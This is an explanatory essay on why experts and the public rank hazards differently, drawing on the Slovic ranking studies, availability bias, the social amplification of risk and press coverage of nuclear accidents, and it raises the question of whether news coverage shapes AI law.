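# Expert and public risk rankings in the nuclear, GMO and AI controversies

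## How risk rankings are made and how news can change them

Experts and the public often rank dangers differently. Researchers have documented such differences over nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops for decades, and commentators have often blamed news coverage for both the differences and the laws that followed. Some people now see the same pattern in artificial intelligence (AI). When the rankings differ, legislatures have to decide which dangers to act on first. Whose ranking does the law then follow, and does news coverage determine that?

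A risk ranking is a stated group's ordering of hazards from most to least risky on a stated measure. The measure can change the order completely. Heart disease kills far more Americans than homicide does, but homicide could easily rank higher if people ordered the two by how frightening they find each death. The group matters as much. An expert is anyone the researchers count as having specialist knowledge, which may mean a reactor engineer in one survey and a machine-learning researcher in another. Readers therefore learn little from a headline about what "experts" fear most unless they also know the experts' field and how the researchers drew their sample.

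The dispute over AI concerns both present harms and existential risk. Present harms are those that AI already causes, or that people say it causes, such as fraud, bias, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), job loss and privacy violations. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The public feared nuclear power and GM crops more than most experts did, whereas the complaint about AI is that news gives too little weight to existential risk, which some experts stress. Existential risk became major news in September 2026, but by then the European Union had already passed its AI Act.

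### What makes a hazard feel risky

Much of what researchers know about public rankings comes from the psychometric paradigm, a method in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for what drives perceived risk. A participant might score a hazard on whether people take it on voluntarily, how far they can control it, how familiar it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once. The researcher then checks which scores rise and fall together across the hazards. Qualities that do so probably reflect one underlying impression, so the researcher merges them into a single dimension. The founding 1978 study covered 30 activities and technologies and reduced nine qualities to two dimensions.

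Dread risk is how catastrophic and uncontrollable a hazard feels. People tend to fear a plane crash, which kills many at once in one place, more than heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more, but one at a time (Nieman Reports, *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*). Unknown risk is how new and poorly understood a hazard seems. A trace of an unfamiliar industrial chemical in tap water would score high, since nobody can see it and few people know what it does. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) and found that dread had more influence than in the original and was more closely tied to whether people choose a risk and can control it.

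A public ranking that differs from an expert one is not necessarily mistaken. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, concluded that lay people have strong, consistent and reasonable views about risk. They judged the lay idea of risk to be richer than the one most technical experts use, because it includes catastrophic potential and harm to future generations as well as death rates. Two people can therefore agree on every death toll and still rank the hazards differently. Experts also err when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing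 the right answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

### Availability and the causes of death

News coverage could alter such judgments by affecting what people remember. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1973 that people judge how frequent something is by how easily cases come to mind, a shortcut known as availability. It often works, since common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as a vivid film or a week of headlines, makes the cases memorable.

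Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, compared people's judgments with official statistics for 41 causes of death in the United States. In their first experiment, 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, judged which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more people, and by what factor. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the league members chose it. On average, the students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many as tornadoes.

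In another experiment, 74 students learned the true death toll for one cause (50,000 from road accidents for some, 1,000 from electrocution for the rest) and estimated the tolls for the other 40. They generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The causes they overestimated relative to others of similar frequency were mostly sensational, such as tornadoes, floods, homicide and accidents. They underestimated less dramatic causes, such as asthma, diabetes and stroke.

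To see whether the press might be responsible, the team counted the deaths from each cause reported in the local daily, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, during alternate months of a year (184 days). Nineteen of the 41 causes never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicides were 23% less common than suicides but were reported 9.6 times as often. Of eight possible predictors, including people's own acquaintance with each cause, the newspaper count correlated best with how much the students overrated a cause (.59 and .56 in the two groups). Participants who first read an explanation of how publicity and vividness distort such guesses did no better than those who had not.

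Slovic and colleagues summarise a 1979 follow-up in which Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic studied two newspapers on opposite coasts. Diseases took almost 100 times as many lives as homicide, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease. People's estimates correlated with the number of deaths reported in the papers at about .70. Holding the true death rates constant raised the correlation to .89 for one paper and .85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues did not conclude from this that the papers misled their readers, because editors may print what readers already consider important, and the journalism literature contains many cases of influence in each direction.

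Later counts of news coverage agree with the early ones. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with mentions of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage. These shares hardly differed between the outlets, despite their different politics. Isch's *Death in the news* followed 14 risks through major American newspapers from 1999 to 2020 and found that changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

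Evidence that readers' judgments are skewed in the same way is much weaker. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that the 1978 team never statistically tested the contrast between dramatic and quiet causes. Pachur did so using their data and data from the two later studies that had measured both media coverage and judgments for the same causes, one from Germany with 45 participants and one from Switzerland with 85. Coverage favoured dramatic causes in all three datasets, though less clearly on one measure in the German data. People's judgments favoured them only in the 1978 data, and the three datasets together gave moderate evidence that judgments are not skewed this way. The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall in their own social circles predicted their judgments in every dataset.

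This weakens the simplest argument against the news, that people think the most heavily reported causes of death are the most common. How much it weakens the argument is less certain, because Pachur's datasets concern how often people die of something, and Pachur leaves open whether coverage affects how risky a technology feels or how much people worry about it. Personal evidence also seems to have steadied people's judgments in these datasets. Nearly everyone knows somebody who has had a stroke, but people have little or no such evidence about reactor accidents or human extinction.

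### From headlines to regulation

News coverage can influence which issues people and politicians treat as important without changing their estimates of risk. This influence is called agenda-setting. After a month of front-page stories about nuclear safety, a reader may name it when a pollster asks what the government should deal with, even if their estimate of the odds of a reactor accident has not changed. Pachur accepts that the evidence for agenda-setting may hold up, even though the evidence that coverage affects people's judgments of frequency does not.

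The effect of news on how people perceive risk is hard to measure. Our World in Data cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. But people in dangerous neighbourhoods have reason both to worry and to follow crime news, so the survey can't establish whether the news caused the concern.

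News coverage also presents different remedies for different risks. In a sample of 1,540 articles, Isch found that pieces on sensational risks often discussed policy, while those on chronic illness focused on what individuals could do for themselves. A regular reader therefore sees homicide presented as a matter for legislation and diabetes as a matter of diet, which could affect what voters ask of a government, independently of how many articles each risk gets.

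*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes the route from an event to a regulation. Social amplification of risk is the theory that media, groups and institutions make the public response to a hazard larger or smaller than its technical assessment would suggest. Information about an event, such as an accident or a report of contamination, passes through "stations": the scientists who assess the risk, the agency in charge, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, friends and colleagues. Each station drops some of the information, stresses other parts and adds an interpretation before passing it on. Alarm tends to grow with the volume of information, open dispute among experts, dramatic presentation and symbolic associations, such as the link between nuclear energy and the mushroom cloud. Balanced reporting may not help much, because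 it is unclear whether reassuring claims can undo the effect of frightening ones.

The public response to an event depends heavily on what people think it means for the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little stir beyond the victims' families, because people feel they understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause an uproar if people take it as a sign that the managers do not understand or control the system. Political groups take up the issue, views harden, and the reaction leads to lost sales, higher insurance costs, political pressure and new regulation. People react to those effects in turn, and the consequences spread to companies and technologies that had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first,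 but worldwide consumption of cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, the nuclear industry faced stricter regulation and greater public opposition, although the radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone.

Stations can also weaken the public's response to a risk. Kasperson and colleagues call this attenuation and give the examples of indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxins (highly carcinogenic contaminants) in peanut butter. The public showed little interest in these risks, which can delay protective measures. Attenuation is the part of the theory relevant to the complaint about AI. But the comparison is imperfect because the harm from radon and smoking was well documented, whereas experts still disagree about the size of the existential risk from AI, and thin coverage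 alone doesn't show that a danger deserved more.

Kasperson and colleagues do not treat experts as a neutral standard either. In 1984, amid strong public concern about food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency focused on those two routes of exposure to the fumigant ethylene dibromide, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Journalists and politicians therefore heard from the start about contaminated food and water, but not about contaminated air.

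They called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks cause a controversy. This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to explain a law, because if a strong reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation, the framework fits any outcome after the fact.

### The news explanation as a chain of four links

According to the news explanation, AI law has given existential risk little weight because news coverage has given it little. Stating this claim as a series of steps makes it testable: news coverage shapes the public's ranking of risks, that ranking shapes politicians' priorities, and those priorities shape the text of the law. The same steps have the opposite result in the nuclear and GM versions, where heavy coverage leads to public fear and then to strict rules.

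| Link | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | A content analysis (systematic coding and counting of what a set of news articles says) from the years before the law took shape | The supposedly neglected danger got ample coverage in those years |
| Public ranking | Surveys in which people order dangers much as the news does, and change their order after coverage changes | The order stays put when coverage changes, or changed first |
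| Politicians' priorities | Speeches, hearings and votes that follow the public ranking in time | Politicians took up a danger that voters ranked low |
| Text of the law | Drafts and amendments that match those priorities | The decisive clauses predate the priorities or contradict them |

Such a test depends mainly on timing, because correlations like those of 1979 cannot show who influenced whom. Politicians also read the news themselves, so coverage may influence them directly without changing the public ranking. A survey would then miss that influence.

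Causes other than news coverage could produce the same law, but the evidence for each would differ. If industry lobbying shaped the law, the draft should become weaker where compliance would cost companies most, however much or little newspapers wrote about the danger. If geopolitics shaped it, mainly through fear of falling behind a rival country, the law should contain exemptions and delays that ministers defend in terms of competition. Existing legal frameworks can also shape it, because officials who already have statutes on product safety or data protection tend to extend them, and the new law then covers the harms that the old categories can describe. The influence of direct expert advice is the easiest to distinguish from that of news coverage, because advisers can persuade a government to act on a danger that newspapers and voters have both ranked low.

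## Nuclear power in the ranking studies

In the best-known comparison of how experts and the public rank nuclear power, *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) had four groups rank the 30 activities and technologies from the founding psychometric study. Their result is better evidence for the narrower claim that experts and lay people meant different things by "risk" than for the belief that experts judge risks more accurately than the public does. It nevertheless became one of the main supports for that belief.

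### Four groups and 30 hazards

Three of the groups came from Eugene, Oregon: 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 college students and 25 members of the Active Club, a community service organisation of business and professional people. The fourth group was 15 professional risk assessors from around the United States.

Participants considered the risk of dying, across American society as a whole, from each of 30 activities and technologies. They ordered these from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 12 meant 20% riskier and 200 meant 20 times as risky. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth.

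The table shows each group's ranks for ten of the 30 hazards, from Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). The last column is for working out how closely the League and the experts agreed.

| Hazard | League | Students | Active Club | Experts | Squared difference, League and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 | 49 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
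| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 | 4 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 | 9 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 | 16 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 29 | 29 | 25 | 1 |

A rank correlation expresses the agreement between two orderings as a single number, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. To calculate it for these rows, first renumber the hazards from 1 to 10 within each group. Nuclear power is then first for the League and eighth for the experts, a difference of 7, which gives 49 when squared. The ten squared differences add up to 92, and the correlation is

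1 − (6 × 92) ÷ (10 × (10² − 1)) = 1 − 552 ÷ 990 ≈ .44

The same calculation for the League and the students gives .92. Nuclear power alone accounts for more than half of the 92, and without it the League and the experts correlate at .73 on the other nine hazards. The ten rows also include the three largest disagreements between the two groups. Across all 30 hazards their correlation is .59, which reflects moderate overall agreement with sharp disagreement about a few items. The Active Club was less worried about nuclear power than the League, but its correlation with the experts across the 30 hazards is slightly lower, at .54.

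Nuclear power has stayed near the top of perceived-risk rankings. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study online in 2013, their ranking of perceived risks correlated at .83 with the original. Nuclear power came second, behind handguns, and X-rays came near the bottom. Only 33 people rated risk in the new study, and the full sample leaned Democratic. Still, the similarity makes it unlikely that the early result was specific to one Oregon town in the 1970s.

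### The opposite gap over X-rays

Experts considered X-rays riskier than the public did, ranking them seventh, while the lay groups ranked them between 17th and 24th. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a classroom handout that reproduces the original death estimates, gives a technical figure of 2,300 deaths a year from X-rays. League members estimated 90 and students 40, too low by factors of about 26 and 58.

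People's fear of radiation therefore depended on its source, as Slovic (1994) pointed out in *Perception of Risk and the Future of Nuclear Power*. They feared radiation from a reactor but hardly thought about radiation from a hospital machine. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, describes the same pattern for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into houses. Surveys in the United States and elsewhere have consistently found that the public sees much less risk in medical X-rays and radon than in nuclear power and nuclear waste. Most radiation experts rate X-rays and radon as riskier than the public does, and nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky.

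X-rays are a closer parallel to the complaint about AI than nuclear power is, because some experts think other people are neglecting the dangers of both X-rays and AI. The parallel is only partial, as it was with radon and smoking, because experts who rank existential risk high are giving weight to a catastrophe that has never happened, much as the League members and students did with nuclear power.

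### Ordinary years and disastrous years

To find out what people had meant by risk, the researchers compared the ratings with the best technical estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 hazards. The correlation was .92 for the experts, .62 for the League, .56 for the Active Club and .50 for the students. *Rating the Risks* concludes that the experts had equated an activity's risk with the number of people it kills each year.

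Lay people ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk even though they thought it killed few people in an average year. League members typically estimated 20 deaths and students 27. These were the lowest estimates either group gave for any of the 30 hazards, including power mowers. Both fell within the range of technical estimates, which ran from 16 to 600.

Their estimates for a disastrous year were very different. Participants said how many times more deaths such a year would bring than an average one, and the researchers multiplied this number by each participant's estimate for an average year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more.

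The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, gave a far lower figure of 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident. This count excludes people who would die years later. The study estimated the odds against such an accident in any one year at about 2,000,000 to 1 with 100 reactors running, so such an accident adds less than 0.002 prompt deaths to the annual average. Anyone who ranks hazards by average annual deaths can practically ignore one, but a person who expects 100,000 deaths in a bad year has good reason to consider it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the puzzle over nuclear power. It explained much less about the other hazards, since few of them can cause a disaster.

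The four groups also rated every hazard on nine qualities. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of all nine, which places it high on both dread risk and unknown risk. People saw X-rays as more familiar, more voluntary and much less likely to kill many people at once. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's replication, where 7 was the worst score, nuclear power averaged 5.97 for catastrophe and 5.28 for dread, compared with 2.01 and 2.49 for X-rays. By then, people saw its risks as somewhat less unknown. Participants still rated it the newest of the 30 hazards, but they thought science understood its risks about as well as those of the average hazard.

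In the original study, all four groups gave broadly similar ratings on the nine qualities. The experts recognized that nuclear power was involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but none of the nine qualities was related to how risky they judged the hazards to be. For League members and students, a combination of dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and the death estimates for ordinary and disastrous years correlated with perceived risk at .95. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether such qualities should count as part of risk, although the two sides also held very different beliefs about how bad an accident could be.

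### Who counted as an expert

The 15 members of the expert group included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer, a biochemist and a government regulator of hazardous materials. Hardly anyone could be a specialist in reactors, handguns, surgery and mountain climbing alike, so the members were well-informed outsiders on most of the hazards listed. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in *The Allegedly Simple Structure of Experts' Risk Perception* (2002) that researchers had drawn a sweeping conclusion about how experts think from a handful of people who were not specialists in the hazards they judged. In Sjöberg's own data, nuclear waste specialists saw smaller risks than the public did, but similar factors helped to explain both groups' judgments.

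The lay groups were not typical of the country either. The 1978 researchers described the League as generally liberal and environmentally minded, and members of a business club might well have been more sympathetic to industry.

*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared experts' judgments of risk with the public's. It found little evidence that the two groups judge risk differently or that experts are more accurate. The early studies had methodological weaknesses, and in the later ones the experts and the public also differed in social and demographic traits that are related to perceived risk. According to *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, by Wright, Bolger and Rowe, only the 30-hazard study had tested accuracy. That test was biased towards the experts. Its instructions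 asked for a judgment of risk, but the researchers compared the answers with annual deaths, so anyone who thought of risk as annual deaths was bound to look more accurate than someone who was also thinking about disasters.

The review gives good reason to doubt that experts are better judges of risk in general, but less reason to doubt the gap over nuclear power, because the surveys Slovic described in 2012 found that gap between the public and people who actually work on radiation.

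Whether radiation experts are right about reactors is a separate question. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) argue in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts estimate probabilities well only under favourable conditions, such as frequent and clear feedback. American weather forecasters work under these conditions, and for some kinds of weather they beat the available statistical methods. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but estimate the frequency of particular hands no better than lay people, apparently because they have no reason to pay attention. Nuclear engineers get very little feedback about how often reactor cores melt, however attentive they are.

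Experts on nuclear power have to rely on models, often fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment with a simpler fault tree, for a car that won't start. Students who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a version without the branches for the starter, the ignition and mischief. That group should have attributed 46.8% to "other" to cover the missing branches, but its figure was only double the first group's. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to missing branches. An expert who overlooks a route to disaster will therefore probably underestimate the total risk without noticing.

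Something similar may have affected the Reactor Safety Study. A committee that reviewed it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but could not say by how much. The physicist John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, went further. He argued that reactors are so complicated that the chance of a serious mistake in the safety analysis is far greater than the tiny accident probability the analysis produces, which makes that probability meaningless. The experts' low ranking of nuclear power therefore depended on a calculation that other experts disputed, though this doesn't show that the public's figure of 100,000 deaths was right.

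### Differences among scientists, and among everyone else

Scientists' views of nuclear risk also vary with their field and employer. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers for *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993) and found that life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, in federal organisations or in private laboratories. A panel of university biologists and a panel of engineers from private laboratories could therefore give quite different "expert" rankings of nuclear power. Neil et al. similarly suggest in *Intuitive Toxicology* that disagreement among experts may fuel disputes over chemicals as much as public misconceptions do.

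Gender and race complicate the comparison further. For *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz asked a random sample of 1,512 Americans by telephone to rate the health risks of 25 hazards from "almost no" risk to "high". Women were more likely than men to rate each hazard a high risk. Most of this difference came from white men, who gave lower ratings than everyone else. Non-white men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. The non-white sample was small (just over 200 people) and included only English speakers, so it may have missed some differences.

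The gap between men and women in perceived risk appears among white people and almost vanishes among others, so biology cannot easily explain it. Lack of scientific knowledge does not explain it well either, since female physical scientists see more risk in nuclear technologies than their male colleagues do, according to a separate finding cited by Flynn and colleagues. Race and gender still predicted perceived risk after the researchers controlled for age, income, education, political orientation and several other variables.

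Risk professionals in the 1970s were probably mostly white men. If the 15 experts were too, some of their calm about nuclear power may have had little to do with expertise, because nuclear plants and nuclear waste were among the hazards on which white men's views differed most from everyone else's. But this cannot explain why the experts ranked X-rays well above where the public did, since white men were slightly less likely than other people to call medical X-rays a high risk. The experts' knowledge of the estimated deaths is a better explanation for that ranking.

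Trust seems to be involved in the low ratings. Flynn and colleagues compared the 246 white men who saw the least risk with the rest of the sample. Of these men, 62.6% said that people could trust the experts and engineers who build, operate and regulate nuclear plants, compared with 39.7% of the others. The 246 men were also better educated and more conservative, and about half of them opposed giving local residents the authority to close a badly run nuclear plant, twice the share among the others. The survey can't show whether trust made them see less risk or the other way around.

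In 1994 Slovic called the nuclear industry's problem a crisis of confidence and argued that trust is much easier to lose than to regain. One act of embezzlement is enough to make clients distrust an accountant, and a hundred honest days afterward do little to restore their trust. A single reactor accident similarly looks like proof of danger, and it takes decades to demonstrate that reactors are safe.

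Slovic's 2012 article adds that people accept X-rays partly because they appreciate the direct personal benefit. Early studies found that people saw very little benefit in nuclear power. By 2013, however, Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated nuclear power as more beneficial to society than X-rays, but also more than three times as risky. Personal benefit may still be part of the explanation, since households don't notice the benefit they get from a particular power station the way patients notice the benefit of an X-ray.

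### What death counts leave out

Slovic defends lay rankings because they reflect more than death rates. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, while another kills nobody for 99 years and then 10,000 in a day. Their average death tolls are the same, but the second could wipe out a whole town, so someone who understands the averages could still prefer the first. Slovic and colleagues note that summary statistics also omit whether people chose the risk and whether those who bear it share in the benefits. Experts have no special authority on these points. Nor would a better risk assessment settle whether society may impose a very small risk on individuals without their consent. Flynn and colleagues asked people this question, and 31.7% of the low-risk white men agreed that it may, compared with 20.8% of the others.

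The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took the opposite side in *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's work. He concluded that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow the statistical evidence. The X-ray figures support him. An estimate of 40 or 90 deaths when the technical figure is 2,300 doesn't express values, and a government that copied it would neglect a real danger. The belief that a reactor accident could kill 100,000 people is also a factual claim, which evidence might correct. Slovic's argument is much stronger for the weight people give to a catastrophe than for their estimates of its size, and the public's ranking of nuclear power combines the two.

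Even a sound ranking would not show a legislature what people want it to do. Fox-Glassman and Weber also asked participants how much safer each activity would have to become to be acceptable. In 1978 people had generally wanted the biggest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but by 2013 that relationship was too weak to be statistically significant. Participants ranked handguns as the greatest risk and on average considered that level of risk roughly acceptable. They wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer. Those who had rated risks considered motor vehicles less risky than nuclear power but wanted them to be nearly eight times safer.

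## Nuclear accidents, the press and energy policy

The lay groups in Eugene ranked hazards before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, so neither the accident nor the reporting of it can explain why League members and students put nuclear power first, though earlier reporting might. The political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter spent much of the 1980s arguing that American journalists distrusted nuclear power and gave the public a false idea of what scientists thought about it.

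### What scientists thought and what reporters wrote

Lichter and Rothman made their case in The Christian Science Monitor's *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?*, just after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. They had polled 1,000 leading scientists and engineers, chosen at random from Who's Who listings. About six considered American reactors safe for every one who didn't, and two in three said they would live near one. Lichter's research centre also compared science journalists with engineers, energy scientists and nuclear specialists. Between 69% and 82% of each expert group favoured rapid nuclear development, compared with 24% of the journalists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* (1994).

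The coverage, like the journalists, leaned against nuclear power. In a content analysis of coverage from 1970 to 1983, Lichter and Rothman found twice as many antinuclear as pro-nuclear stories on network television and in the leading newsmagazines. Among the experts cited, critics of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in the newsmagazines and five to one on television. Viewers who judged scientific opinion by the experts on television would have wrongly concluded that most scientists opposed nuclear power. Critics were cited more often partly because antinuclear scientists wrote much more for the general public than their colleagues did, and less for academic journals.

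Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, concluded that journalists' ideologies influenced their coverage, and that the coverage was partly responsible for the public's mistaken idea of what scientists believed. The claim about the public has better support than the claim about ideology. The surveys show only that journalists' opinions and the coverage leaned in the same direction, and Lichter's own centre conceded that this did not prove deliberate slanting. Support for "rapid" development is also a view about policy, and a reporter could oppose it because of the cost while thinking reactors safe. Plutzer (1998) notes in *Ideology and Elites Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies* that research from several traditions traces elite opinion on the safety of new technologies mainly to politics, so the influence of ideology is not limited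 to journalists.

The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *Nuclear Power*, compared press coverage with deaths. In an index of the *New York Times* for 1974 to 1978, he found about 120 entries a year on road accidents, which killed 50,000 Americans annually, 50 on industrial accidents (12,000 deaths) and 20 on asphyxiation (4,500 deaths). Each of these causes got between two and five entries per thousand deaths. Accidents involving radiation got 200 entries a year and, by Cohen's account, killed nobody in the period. He ended the count before 1979 so that coverage of Three Mile Island would not inflate it.

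Cohen campaigned for nuclear power, but the disparity is too large to blame on that. Dividing coverage by deaths is a flawed measure, because a hazard whose main danger is a rare disaster will seem to get too much attention until the disaster happens. Much of the news about radiation in those years was also probably about an ongoing political dispute, and an index count can't separate that from scare stories.

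Cohen's account of research on emergency reactor cooling is more damaging to the press than the count. In 1970 and 1971, crude small-scale experiments suggested that a reactor's emergency cooling system might fail when needed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of Boston-area scientists, publicised the problem in 1972, and it received very wide coverage. Better experiments later in the decade suggested otherwise, and by 1979 conclusive tests had shown that the system would work well. Cohen complains that the media neglected this result, and recalls that for years afterwards he met activists eager to explain why the cooling could never work.

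In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani examined television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated columns from 1945 until after Chernobyl. They sorted the coverage into seven "packages", each a ready-made account of what nuclear power means. In the "progress" package, it brings prosperity. In "runaway", people have unleashed something they can't control, and in "public accountability", companies profit from nuclear power while hiding the dangers. The other four present it as a route to energy independence, a devil's bargain, a bad investment, or a worse choice than conservation and solar power.

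Gamson and Modigliani compare press coverage of two partial meltdowns. The press paid very little attention to the first, at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, when "progress" was almost the only account of nuclear power in circulation. By the time of the second, at Three Mile Island in 1979, a decade of argument had made the "runaway" and "public accountability" packages familiar. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes a *Time* cover with a picture of the reactor and the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". The difference in coverage suggests that journalists took up a critique that activists and dissenting scientists had already developed, then brought it to a far larger audience. Gamson and Modigliani treated media discourse and public opinion as parallel systems, however, and did not claim that one produced the other.

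### Accidents as tests of opinion

In 1971, 58% of Americans said they would be willing to have nuclear plants in their communities. By 1980 only 28% were willing and 63% were opposed. The Los Angeles Times says this shift began in the 1970s, so Three Mile Island accounts for only part of it.

Observers disagreed about how well reporters covered the Three Mile Island accident. David Rubin, who chaired a government task force on the subject, said reporters knew "shockingly little" about nuclear power. The task force called the reporting of radiation "abysmally inadequate" and compared the figures to a baseball score that leaves out the teams. The sociologist Allan Mazur found the reports generally accurate and traced most of the errors to government and company sources, according to Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media*. Both could be right, because a correct radiation reading is little use to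 a family deciding whether to leave if nobody tells them what reading is normal.

Mazur argued more broadly that opposition to a technology rises and falls with the amount of press coverage, whatever its tone. If so, the accuracy of the coverage would matter little to the level of opposition. The claim is hard to test on accidents, because a serious accident both worries people and draws coverage, so opposition and coverage would rise together even if the coverage had no effect of its own.

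Chernobyl provided something close to a natural experiment. In early April 1986, Timothy McDaniels gave a risk questionnaire to 22 mid-career graduate students in public management at Carnegie Mellon University. The reactor exploded later that month. In late May, he gave the same questions to 55 people, including 19 different students from the same programme. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared the two sets of answers, which were given on scales from 1 to 7.

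| Quality of nuclear power | Students before | Students after | Everyone surveyed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 5.36 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Severity (how surely a mishap kills) | 5.52 | 4.84 | 4.71 |
| Knowledge (7 = risk least known to those exposed) | 4.86 | 4.21 | 4.78 |
| Overall risk | 4.00 | 4.36 | 3.92 |

Dread rose, but people became less sure that a nuclear mishap would be fatal, perhaps because the authorities had confirmed few deaths by late May. This split is surprising because dread and severity normally move together so closely that researchers merge them. Ratings of overall risk hardly changed. The groups were so small that only the change in dread came near statistical significance (p = .06 among the students), and a modest real change in the other ratings could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, weeks of intense news coverage of the worst reactor accident in history did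 not produce a large jump in this sample's ratings. McDaniels suggests that the accident may have reinforced fears people already had.

Some of those fears may be older than nuclear power. An article from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, traces them to images of uncanny scientists, mysterious rays and universal doom that people associated with radioactivity decades before the discovery of fission. If so, reporters in 1979 were writing for readers who already had these images in mind, which would help to explain why the same readers accepted X-rays from a family doctor.

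The evidence from Fukushima, where a tsunami disabled a Japanese nuclear plant's cooling in March 2011, is mostly anecdotal. In *Nuclear News Meltdown*, Lichter (2011) blamed alarming headlines for panic buying of iodine tablets on the American West Coast, some 5,000 miles from the leak. Lichter contrasted those headlines with the low-key reports of Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, which got part of the credit for the lack of panic in Japan. But Slovic described fear, anger and distrust in Japan after the accident, so calm reporting did not preserve confidence.

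### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

If public fear ended the growth of American nuclear power, it did so mostly before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to Cohen's figures, orders peaked at close to 50 plants a year in 1973–74 and then collapsed. Utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident. Rifas noted in about 2007 that every commercial nuclear project ordered in the United States for more than three decades had later been cancelled, a period that began several years before the accident.

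Weak demand explains much of this. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, fast enough to double every decade, and then slowed to less than half that rate. Utilities that had ordered plants for the old rate of growth no longer needed them. Costs were also rising. Lanouette reports in *Nuclear Power in America* that New York's Shoreham plant took 12 years and $4.2 billion to complete, and California's Diablo Canyon took 17 years and $5.6 billion.

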